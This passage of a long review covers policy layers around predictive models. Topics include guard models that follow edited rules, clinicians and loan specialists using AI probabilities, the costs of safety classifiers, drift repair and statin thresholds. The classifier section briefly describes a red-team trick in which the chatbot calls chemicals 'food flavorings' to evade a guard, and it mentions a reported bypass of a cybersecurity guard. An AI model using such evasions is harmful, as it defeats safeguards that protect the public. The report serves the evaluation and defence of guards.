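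The edits covered who may receive information, what may be published, where data may be stored, how long it may be kept and who may authorise security work. For each, Hu and colleagues wrote six cases whose verdict should change and six whose verdict should stay the same.

| Output | Right when the verdict should change | Right when it should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant or violation | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
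| Safe or unsafe | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

Storage times caused most of the errors. When the limit fell from 90 to 30 days, the first output stayed at "compliant" for all six actions that now broke the rule. The second output changed correctly on those six, but it labelled six other actions "unsafe" although they kept data for only 14 days. An operator who tested only the cases that should change would have found no errors in the second output and chosen it.

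These samples are small. A guard that gets 30 out of 30 right could still have a true error rate of nearly 10%. With only five kinds of rule, one failure also changes the totals a lot.

The guard handled changes to categories less well than changes to a limit. When Hu and colleagues split one category into finer ones, the guard labelled 20 of 24 actions correctly, or 83%. The four it got wrong were the only ones the change affected, so the overall accuracy hid its failure to apply the new distinction. When "credential access" gained a subtype for password files, the guard classified reading a password file as a harmless workspace action.

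Editing the policy changes what an agent does only if the classifier's verdict also reaches the part of the system that acts. In Jev-Guard, a separate permission check decides whether an agent's action goes ahead, and it doesn't use the edited rules. An operator who shortens the storage limit in those rules therefore changes the guard's verdict but not what the agent may do. Hu and colleagues designed it this way because an investigator may have good reason to save a phishing email that the guard correctly labels as harmful.

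### Whose reading of the policy counts

For all these tests, the researchers have to supply a correct verdict for each edited policy. Song and colleagues had three models describe each image by features such as visible weapons or a medical setting, took the majority answer, and used a program to apply the rules to those features. This makes every label traceable to a specific rule, but it also fixes one interpretation of terms such as "medical setting" in advance. People who judged the images without seeing the labels agreed with the labels in 88% to 90% of cases, so a guard that scored much higher would be matching the researchers' interpretation more closely than another person does.

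Bai and colleagues used language models to write new rules and check that the intended verdicts followed from them. Hu and colleagues used explicit conditions, such as a number of days. These leave no doubt about the right answer, but they are also the easiest kind of rule to edit. Many real policies contain terms such as "significant harm" or "legitimate purpose", and the people who enforce the policies decide case by case what those terms mean. A guard could follow every edit in these experiments and still disagree with a company's own reviewers about such a term. OpenAI tested guards on its internal policies, which is closer to this situation, but it did not edit the policies between runs.

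The edits were also small. Most changed one rule, limit or category, whereas a new law can redefine several terms at once and create exceptions that interact. Weng and colleagues rewrote whole policies but caution that their results may not hold for documents with hundreds of clauses or for specialised legal language.

A company can run a more relevant test on its own policy. Hu and colleagues recommend scoring the cases that an edit affects separately from those it should not affect. For the shorter storage limit, the people who wrote the rule could label a few dozen actions that keep data for 30 to 90 days, and a few dozen that keep it for shorter or longer. This takes far fewer labels than training a new classifier, and the company would learn whether the guard follows the edit before relying on it.

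## Studies of people who must act on a prediction

In most of the experiments so far, software applied the threshold or the written policy. In many hospitals and banks, a person instead reads the model's output, combines it with other information and decides. Gans's Theorem 2 assumes that this person makes the best possible use of the probability, without effort. In experiments, radiologists, fact-checkers and loan specialists all fell short of that.

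### Radiologists with an AI's probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays and did not use the histories. Before starting, the radiologists studied the AI's accuracy record and 50 example cases. According to Gans's account of an earlier version of the paper, they also knew the AI's scores were well calibrated.

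Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's probability with the AI's reached 0.88, so using both could predict better than using the AI alone.

The radiologists didn't achieve that gain. When they saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's and took 4% longer over the reading, but their average accuracy did not improve. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' judgments when the predicted probability of a condition was very low, but made those judgments worse when it was intermediate.

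Someone who reasons correctly can't do worse on average by learning more. To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues looked at radiologists who had read the same cases with and without the AI, and fitted the formula

log-odds with AI = b · (evidence from AI) + d · (log-odds without AI).

Correct reasoning would give b = d = 1, counting only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to the radiologist. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI much too little weight. They also treated its opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

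Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a shadow puts the chance at 40%. If the AI also gives 40% because of the same shadow, it adds no information, and the answer should stay at 40%. Treating the AI's estimate as new evidence, at full weight, would raise the answer to 80%. The estimated weights raise it to 53%, which is still too high. Now suppose the AI gives 1%, because of evidence the radiologist missed. The right answer is then about 6%. The estimated weights give 27%, which is better than the radiologist's 40% but much too high.

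Double-counting can make decisions worse than having no AI, but Agarwal and colleagues proved that underweighting the AI can't do so by itself. Neither mistake is about where to put the threshold, so training the AI with a particular relative weight on false positives and false negatives wouldn't obviously correct them.

### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues recommend using the AI's score to decide who handles each case. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10. From the radiologists' follow-up decisions, they estimated that the typical radiologist treats a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which implies following up when the probability of the condition exceeds about 33%.

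For airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung), the AI should decide almost every case alone if a miss costs less than $100. Even if a miss costs vastly more, radiologists should read only about half the cases, and most of those without seeing the AI's probabilities. Compared with having a radiologist read everything, dividing cases between radiologists and the AI to minimize the total cost of errors would also save $4.90 per case in reading time.

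This advice is compatible with separation because software can apply the hospital's threshold wherever the AI decides alone. If the hospital follows the advice, no one has to combine two overlapping opinions.

This result may not hold for every radiologist, since 48% improved with the AI's help. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, though people with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. The experiment also can't show what longer training or regular feedback would do.

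A follow-up with a different task, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), gave a partly contrary result. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They got calibrated probabilities from GPT-4o, and answered questions beforehand to check that they understood what "calibrated" meant.

| Who decides | What participants see | Accuracy |
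|---|---|---|
| Participants | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| Participants | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| Participants | One of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise participants | Only the average for the cases they get | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise participants | The AI's exact probability | 74.9% |

Here the AI's help did raise accuracy, by more than 3 percentage points. But when the AI alone decided the high-confidence cases, showing people its probabilities for the others added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The AI alone would have scored about 73.3%, so people were still useful for the low-confidence cases.

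These participants also relied too little on the AI, though apparently for a different reason. The researchers traced this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own judgment. For example, 29% of the statements that participants called certainly false were true.

Dividing cases may become less useful as models improve. The same researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best division would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Radiologists may keep more of an advantage as long as they have clinical histories that the AI lacks.

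*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with an AI's advice did worse, on average, than the better of the person and the AI alone.

### When a less informative tool serves the user better

Gans reads the radiologists' results as a sign that using probabilities takes effort, and derives the consequences in Theorem 3. The user can ignore the tool and act on the base rate, or make the effort to use it. This effort is proportional to mutual information, as the effort of learning can be in Gans's model of training. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, a tool with embedded preferences is less informative, so it leads to worse decisions but takes less effort to use. If the user would use whichever tool they were given, the embedded one is better when the reduction in effort outweighs the loss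 in decision quality. It is also better if the user would ignore the more informative tool but not the embedded one.

The two predictors from the earlier worked example, with its base rate of 30%, show how this can happen. The preference-free tool flags 47% of patients at a risk of 63.3%, and the half-embedded tool flags 64% at 46.7%. Both clear the rest. They carry about 0.30 and 0.17 nats of information (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the costs of a miss and a false alarm are scaled to add up to 1, these are the gains from using each tool, after paying for attention:

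| Price per nat | Preference-free, 20% threshold | Embedded, 20% threshold | Preference-free, 40% threshold | Embedded, 40% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.081 | 0.026 |
| 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.021 | Ignored |
| 0.4 | Ignored | 0.005 | Ignored | Ignored |

With a 20% threshold and no tool, a hospital would treat everyone, so a tool is useful only for the patients it clears. The preference-free tool clears more patients but requires 80% more attention. The embedded tool is the better choice when the penalty per nat of attention is between about 0.25 and 0.43. Above 0.35, this hospital wouldn't use the preference-free tool.

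Without a tool, a hospital with a 40% threshold would treat nobody, so it needs the tool to find the patients worth treating. A flagged patient's probability is 46.7%, barely above the threshold, so the embedded tool is never better, whatever the penalty for attention. When that penalty is 0.3, two hospitals that differ only in their thresholds would therefore need different tools.

The result depends on Gans's use of mutual information to measure attention. A designer could turn the preference-free tool into the embedded one by randomly flagging 32% of the patients it had cleared. In the theorem this helps the first hospital, because a less accurate flag carries less information and so counts as easier to use. But a doctor presumably reads a flag with the same effort either way. Mutual information seems a more plausible measure for a tool that gives many different scores, where a user has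 more to take in.

The radiologist experiment doesn't test the theorem either, because it compared radiologists with and without an AI rather than with two differently trained AIs. Double-counting explains why extra information could make decisions worse, even if attending to it takes no effort.

### Simpler displays

Gans also gives the main reply to Theorem 3. The theorem assumes that users can't simplify the tool's output themselves, but the tool's designer can simplify it for them. A hospital could keep the more informative predictor and show doctors a risk band or a recommendation. If needs change, the hospital can redraw the bands without retraining the predictor.

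Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested this in *Calibrated Coarsening* with about 150 loan specialists, who averaged 12 years of experience. Each decided on 60 real past applications and earned ten cents for every correct decision. They worked without an AI, saw its exact score, or were told only whether the score was above a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%.

The 50% cutoff worked best. The specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate with it than with the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than without the AI. They were also about 7% faster than with the exact score.

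A message with less information can help because it groups doubtful cases with clear ones. Suppose a specialist underrates the AI and would turn down an applicant if shown a score of 55%. The message "above 50%" could also describe an applicant with a score of 90%, so it may persuade the specialist to approve the loan. The same grouping can do harm when the specialist knows something important that the AI doesn't. The specialists in this experiment had no such knowledge, which favoured the simple message. Agarwal and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, the AI would have done even better by deciding alone.

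In their own fact-checking experiment, people did have useful knowledge. Simplifying the score made no measurable difference, and it didn't correct people's mistakes. The version with three probabilities showed 24%, 57% or 81%, the averages of three bands, and matched the exact score almost perfectly.

A recommendation shows users a prediction already combined with a preference about errors. The best cutoff was 50% because both kinds of error were equally bad for the specialists. A lender who thought an unpaid loan nine times as bad as a lost customer would need a cutoff of 90%. The weaker results at 30% and 70% suggest that a badly placed cutoff loses much of the benefit, so the display has to change whenever the relative harm of the errors does. Users who weigh the errors differently also need different messages, because someone who sees only "below 50%" can't tell whether the score is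 above 20%.

Guo and Spiess study an algorithm that shows the user a few facts about each case, such as the most surprising entries in a job application, and makes no recommendation. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also beat showing all 43 facts, because the simulated user didn't always draw the right conclusions from the extra ones. No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether real users would benefit.

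### Letting users choose

If users weigh errors and handle probabilities differently, one solution is to let them adjust the system. Dreyfuss and Hoong offered the loan specialists a choice of display, with money at stake. Over half preferred a yes-or-no message or no AI to the full score. Those who chose the message were willing to give up more than a third of their per-case bonus to get it.

That is a high price for the accuracy they could expect, because four more correct decisions in every hundred are worth only 4% of a bonus per case. The specialists may have valued having less work to do, which would fit Gans's idea that attention takes effort, or they may have overestimated how much the message would help. Those who preferred no AI would probably make more mistakes without it.

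Dreyfuss and Hoong also considered choosing the display for each specialist, using that person's past decisions to predict which would suit them best. About 45% would get a display other than the 50% cutoff, with an average predicted gain of 2.5 percentage points. The gains from AI help differed a lot between people. For instance, they were nearly four times as large for men as for women, although both did about equally well without AI help.

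The specialists chose only how to see the score, and the bonus fixed how bad each kind of error was for everyone. Choosing a display well is therefore only indirect evidence about whether people can set their own weights or rules, as they would have to with a generator that mixes objectives in proportions chosen by the user. Agarwal and colleagues didn't need radiologists to set weights, because they inferred from the radiologists' decisions how much worse they considered one kind of error than the other. A hospital could set its first threshold in the same way, then ask its doctors whether they agree with the relative weight it gives the two errors.

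## Engineering reports on running and maintaining the layers

A hospital that applies a threshold to a risk score makes one comparison per patient, which takes almost no computation. A company that puts a guard model behind a chatbot has to run a second model on its traffic and keep that model working as the chatbot, the users and the rules change. OpenAI and Anthropic have described some of the computation and maintenance this requires.

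### Cheap checks before expensive ones

OpenAI's internal guard, Safety Reasoner, takes too much time and compute to run on every message. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), small, fast classifiers first pick out content on topics such as biology or self-harm, and Safety Reasoner reviews only what they select. OpenAI tunes these classifiers to miss as little as possible, even if they send it a lot of harmless content.

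In some cases the user doesn't have to wait for Safety Reasoner's verdict, and OpenAI intervenes later if the content is unsafe. This is reasonable for text that the system can cut off or withdraw. It would work less well for an agent that deletes files, because the files may be gone before the verdict arrives.

Even with these savings, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some launches. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of safety computing, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the real risks. In September 2026, OpenAI also began monitoring for misaligned behaviour in all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. It reported a "significant compute cost" but gave no figure.

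Anthropic has published more detail about its Constitutional Classifiers, which are guards trained on synthetic examples based on written rules, mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version required 23.7% more computing and caused 0.38% more refusals of harmless queries.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared that design with three newer ones. They also paid people to look for ways around each system and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

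| Design | Computing (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Two stages | 28 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The previous design checked prompts and answers separately, so an attacker could ask the chatbot to call chemicals "food flavorings" and the answer would look harmless on its own. The exchange classifier checks each answer together with its prompt, which makes this trick harder but takes 50% more computing.

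In the two-stage design, a small classifier processes all the traffic and sends about 10% of it to a classifier that costs three times as much per input. The small classifier still accounts for 77% of the total cost because it processes about ten times as much traffic.

The production system replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the generator's internal activations. The generator computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a generator with 27 billion parameters uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

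The production system ran for a month alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 to the second stage, and the system flagged 50 for refusal. The probe can raise 110 alarms for every refusal because a false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation. Anthropic estimates the total overhead at about 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

The other improvements are less certain than the savings. Anthropic advertises a fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the table lists the previous generation at 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs refused less often than the final one. The production system had one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about four, so luck could explain part of the difference.

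### Refusals and fallbacks

Those refusal rates are for guards that cover a narrow set of topics. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its guards covered most requests about biology and chemistry and a wide range of cybersecurity work. They triggered in just under 5% of sessions. The system then passed the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is less frustrating for users than a refusal.

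Despite the average of 5%, people who work in the affected fields see large losses. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and attributes the fall to the safeguards. On a test of agents, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for tasks that the guards diverted. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the guards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

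Anthropic has since narrowed the guards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1* (Anthropic) reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session for Fable 5.1. But with that release Anthropic also began to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% reduction reflects both a more accurate guard and a more permissive policy. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's guards were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

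These revisions also show how long it takes to change rules stored in a guard's weights. For biology, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules, generating new training data, retraining the guard and testing it. In June, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity guard, Anthropic trained a new one within 18 days of the US government's response. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new guard blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. Because the guard is separate from the generator, Anthropic could leave Fable 5 itself unchanged, but it still had to retrain the guard. OpenAI says updating Safety Reasoner's policies is faster than retraining a classifier, but doesn't say by how much.

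### When separation pays for itself

A company can estimate which design is cheaper from four numbers. Let R be the number of policy revisions per year, K the cost of retraining a model after each one, N the number of requests per year, and a the extra cost per request of running a separate layer. Separation is cheaper when

R · K > N · a.

In an example with invented numbers, retraining a model for a revised policy costs $50,000, including new labels and tests, and a guard that reads the policy costs a tenth of a cent per request. At 200 million requests a year, the guard costs $200,000, the same as four retrainings. Separating the policy from the model therefore costs less if the company expects more than four revisions a year.

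Now suppose the company adds a first filter that costs $0.00002 per request and passes 5% of the traffic to the guard. The extra cost per request becomes

a = $0.00002 + 0.05 · $0.001 = $0.00007,

or $14,000 a year. The table shows how many revisions per year make the two designs equally expensive:

| Requests per year | Guard reads everything | Guard reads 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.4 | 0.03 |
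| 200 million | 4 | 0.28 |
| 2 billion | 40 | 2.8 |

A company that handles 2 billion requests and makes six policy revisions a year should embed its policy in the model if the guard has to read everything, but should keep the policy separate if the company can use the filter.

If the filter selects content by topic and the company adds a rule about a new topic, such as legal advice, the guard won't receive the relevant messages until someone retrains the filter. The filter also limits the share of violations the system can catch. If it passes on 95% of violations and the guard catches 90% of those, the system catches only 85.5%.

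The rule leaves out several costs, including testing each new version of a written policy. If each test costs $10,000, a revision saves only $40,000, and the break-even point without a filter rises from four revisions to five. Wrong refusals can cost more than computing. If the guard wrongly refuses 0.05% of requests and each refusal costs the company $1 in lost business, wrong refusals add $0.0005 per request, seven times the cost of running the filter and the guard. Embedded policies cause wrong refusals too, so the comparison should include only the difference in refusal costs between the designs.

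The harm from delay is harder to estimate. A company that needs three weeks to retrain its model keeps applying the old rule during that time, which may be unacceptable if the law requires the new rule or if the new rule closes a dangerous gap.

Faster hardware would favour separation. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, describe a chip that would return a small guard model's result in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times as fast as an NVIDIA B300. The chip hasn't been built, so these speeds are estimates from its design. It fixes the model's architecture in the silicon but lets the operator load new weights, so a retrained guard model could run on the same chip.

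### Thresholds that fit only one model

A policy layer can stop working when the predictor changes, even if the policy stays the same. The break-even rule doesn't account for this. Suppose a bank blocks payments with a fraud score of at least 0.8, then switches to a model that ranks payments better but gives less extreme scores. Fraud that used to score 0.9 now scores 0.7, so the bank blocks almost no fraud. Calibrating both models would prevent this, because a score of 0.8 would then mean the same chance of fraud under both.

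*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) warns that a threshold set by hand may become invalid when the model is updated with new data, and recommends relearning the threshold from held-out examples. The paper also describes two ways that systems come to depend on the exact output of an old model.

A *correction cascade* begins when a team needs a model for a slightly different problem and trains a small correction on top of an existing model. For example, a second hospital might adjust the first hospital's pneumonia scores for its own patients, and the second hospital's children's ward might then adjust those scores again. Each correction takes little work. But if the first hospital fixes an error in its model, the later corrections will still compensate for that error, and the children's ward may get worse predictions. Eventually nobody can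 improve one of the models without making the system as a whole worse.

*Undeclared consumers* are systems that use a model's output without its maintainers knowing. The bank's marketing department might take fraud scores from a log file to decide which customers get offers. When the fraud team replaces its model, the offers change too, and the fraud team has no reason to check them. Restricting access to the scores helps because it forces other teams to ask. Separation makes both problems more likely, since its main attraction is letting many users share one predictor.

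Recent guards have similar dependencies. The linear probe in Anthropic's production system takes little compute because it reads the activations of one generator, so a new generator needs a new probe. A classifier that reads only the text doesn't have to be replaced for this reason.

The settings of a staged system also interact. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system with two thresholds, in which the extra cost depends on the share of cases that fall between them. The pipeline in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) sends a case to a slower stage if its score is within a set margin of the threshold. For toxic comments, the threshold was 0.15. With a margin of 0.05, only scores from 0.10 to 0.20 went to the slower stage. Widening the margin to 0.15 sent all scores from 0 to 0.30 there, which was most of the traffic, and the average delay rose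 from 58.6 to 74.5 milliseconds. On four other tasks, the same change made little difference to accuracy. An operator who lowers a threshold to enforce a stricter policy could therefore also slow the system down.

Defining thresholds by their effect is one way to make them transferable. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their guards to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This removes differences in the scale of the scores, but WildChat may not resemble a company's own traffic. The last-generation system and the exchange classifier were both set this way, yet one refused almost twice as much production traffic as the other.

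A written policy can also become tied to one guard. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says early tests suggest the guard works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although it can handle about 10,000. The guide also says adding more policies to the same prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. A company that has shortened and reworded its policy to suit this guard will have to test it again if it switches to another.

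### Adapting a guard without retraining it

A guard may have the wrong policy in its weights from the start, or it may get worse as users send it new kinds of content, which engineers call *drift*. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) proposes a small layer that addresses both problems without changing the guard.

The layer consists of two linear probes that take the guard's internal activations as input. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong under the company's policy, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. If the estimated chance of an error is above one half, the system reverses the verdict. Each probe has only a few thousand parameters and is trained on labelled examples of the company's policy, so the policy is still stored in trained weights, but in a very small set of them.

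Sandoval and Topcu tested this on three guards and two public data sets. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, produced the correct labels by applying the written policy. In cells with two figures, the first is for the guard alone and the second for the guard with the probes.

| Guard and data set | Agreement with the policy | Missed violations caught | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
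| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama-Guard-3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement rose in every case, but sometimes with a downside. On the first data set, Beaver caught 81% of the violations it had previously missed, but it also blocked nearly five times as many harmless items as before. A company that didn't want this trade-off could require a higher estimated chance of error before reversing a "safe" verdict. The probes' estimates are well calibrated, so the company could calculate that cutoff from how bad it considers each of the two types of error.

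The gains also depend on how GPT-5-Nano applies the policy. When Sandoval and Topcu compared the guard's verdicts with human labels instead, agreement fell in two of the six cases. In those two, the guard's initial verdicts were closer to the human labels than GPT-5-Nano's were.

They also tested a new rule, which counts an assistant's promise to help with a harmful request as a violation even if the answer contains nothing harmful. Two of the guards had no training on this rule and caught about 12 percentage points fewer violations of it than of familiar rules. The probes brought them to within 1.8 points of their level on familiar rules on one data set, but a gap remained on the other.

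### Detecting and repairing drift

To simulate drift, Sandoval and Topcu mixed ten unfamiliar categories of harm into Llama-Guard-3's traffic, one at a time, slowly raising each category's share to 30%. A monitor that requires no labels counted how often the probes flagged a likely error. It detected the drift in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of the traffic, but raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs without drift. A standard statistical test on the guard's scores also detected the drift in all 100 runs, slightly later, at 13.4%, and raised no false alarms. The simpler test may be the better choice for detection alone.

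The probes' main advantage is that engineers can repair them. After an alarm, the system's operators label a few hundred recent items and retrain the probes. They accept the update if the share of violations caught and the share of harmless items blocked are each no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the drift. Retraining met this standard in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels and never more than 1,500. It met the standard in 87 cases with as many labels as the data could supply.

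The accepted update caught more violations than the old probes in only 44 of the 79 cases counted as repaired, and the median improvement was 1.4 points. The measurements had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so the acceptance test could easily pass an update that did nothing useful.

Sandoval and Topcu retrained the guard for one case they could not otherwise fix. The new guard caught 6.3 points more violations on average but blocked too many harmless items in four of five runs. After they refitted the probes to it, all five runs met the standard. This is a small, recent example of a problem that Sculley and colleagues described, in which improving one component can break the system's overall behaviour until engineers adjust the parts that depend on it.

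Repeated drift was harder to handle. In five sequences, a new category of harm followed each successful repair, and the monitor then treated the earlier categories as normal traffic. Three sequences ended with a case that the probes couldn't repair. The other two ended when a new category triggered no alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labels the data that would show whether the guard is failing, so a company that uses such a monitor should label a random sample at regular intervals.

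The method also needs access to the guard's activations. A company that rents a guard over the internet gets at most a score, and probes that used only the score caught far fewer of the violations the guard had missed. Nobody has yet tested the repair process on naturally occurring drift.

### Audit trails, hidden rules and missing guards

A separate layer can leave a much clearer record than a tuned generator. OpenAI's guide suggests that the guard return the number of the violated rule and a short reason with each verdict. A company that also keeps its policies under version control can look up which policy text applied to a blocked message, see who changed that text, and restore the earlier version. Before releasing a new policy, it can run the guard on old messages to see which verdicts change. Developers can also store every version of a generator's weights, but they can't tell which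 rule changed by comparing two versions.

The guard's stated reasons are weaker evidence than the record of versions. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of its open guards can contain invented content, including statements that don't reflect the policy the guard received. A reviewer can use the reasons to find likely mistakes, but they don't prove how the guard reached its verdict.

A layer that is easy to change can make a system harder for outsiders to audit. The Batch points out that Anthropic can retune Fable 5's guards at any time, so any test score obtained with them on may stop being accurate. Outside testers would need the version numbers of both the model and its guards to reproduce a result.

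An operator can also hide a layer completely. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with restrictions on helping to develop advanced language models, and didn't tell users when these applied. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised after criticism and made the restrictions visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and quicker to release. Users now see each fallback, and developers using the API get a reason for each refusal.

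Operators benefit from being able to remove a layer. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic can offer the public one policy and vetted security firms another without training two models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same kind of access for the latest version of the model.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight generator can run it without the guard. Fine-tuning can also remove behaviour that the developer trained into the weights, but that takes data, computing and some skill, whereas leaving out the guard takes no effort. The developer can therefore offer a guard to companies that want one, but can't make others use it.

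Operators can also disconnect a guard by mistake, or fail to notice that an agent's permissions don't depend on it, as in Jev-Guard. They could then believe that a new rule is in force when it isn't. The simplest safeguard is to test the complete system after every change by sending it a request that the new rule forbids and checking that the system doesn't carry it out.

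## Cases in which the rules changed

Outside experiments, a policy layer changes when a medical panel, a legislature or a company decides that it should. The five cases below differ in which part of the system changed in response and how long that took.

### A new risk calculator for heart disease

American doctors decide who should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, partly by estimating each patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. For many years they made this estimate with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which researchers had fitted to data from about 25,000 people, some born before 1930. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) reports that these equations overestimate today's risk by 40% to 80%. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced a replacement, PREVENT,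 based on data from more than 3 million adults.

PREVENT ranks patients about as well as the old equations, but its estimates are typically 40% to 50% lower. A doctor who switched to PREVENT and kept the old treatment threshold of 7.5% would have stopped offering statins to many patients whose health hadn't changed. Spitz and colleagues cite a projection that 14.3 million fewer Americans would have qualified. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* tested the same switch on 36,430 primary care patients who weren't taking statins, and the number eligible fell by 78.2%.

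The cardiology societies avoided this by changing the thresholds along with the predictor. Their March 2026 guideline, the first full revision in nearly eight years, redefined every risk category. The last two columns show the share of adults aged 30 to 79 in each category, which Spitz and colleagues estimated from a national health survey.

| Ten-year risk category | Old equations | PREVENT | Adults, old equations | Adults, PREVENT |
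|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | under 5% | under 3% | 55.0% | 56.8% |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% | 12.2% | 14.6% |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% | 23.0% | 19.2% |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | 9.7% | 9.4% |

Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* that doctors should now start treatment at a risk of 5% and may offer it from 3% after discussing it with the patient.

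The panel chose 3% by weighing benefit against harm, much as the threshold formula does. A moderate dose of a statin prevents about 35% of heart attacks and strokes, so at a ten-year risk of q, doctors must treat 1/(0.35q) patients to prevent one heart attack or stroke. At 3%, that is about 95 patients. Treating roughly the same number causes one new case of diabetes, the most common serious side effect. Above 3%, statins prevent more than one heart attack or stroke for each case of diabetes they cause. Counting these harms as equal is a value judgment, and the panel acknowledged that they aren't equally severe. Someone who thought a heart attack or stroke was twice as bad as diabetes would put the break-even point at 1.5%.

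Trials already supported a cutoff of about 3% in 2013, but that year's panel set the lowest cutoff at 5% because it suspected that the old equations overestimated risk. The old threshold therefore included a correction for an error in the predictor, and it made sense only as long as doctors used that predictor.

Even with the new thresholds, Spitz and colleagues estimate that the number of people eligible for statins rose from 31.0 million to 42.2 million, or from 39.8% to 54.3% of the adults they studied. About 12.9 million people gained eligibility and 1.6 million lost it. The new thresholds can't explain the increase, since the share of adults at intermediate or high risk fell from 32.7% to 28.6%. Most of it must come from other rules the panel also changed, such as new recommendations for people with kidney disease and for younger adults with a high 30-year risk. An earlier study by the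 same research group found that the number of people eligible for treatment hardly changed under the 2025 blood pressure guideline, which adopted PREVENT with an adjusted threshold and left the other rules mostly unchanged.

The rule about 30-year risk changes the outcome being predicted, so setting a new threshold can't implement it. Doctors could apply the rule immediately only because PREVENT already predicted 30-year risk.

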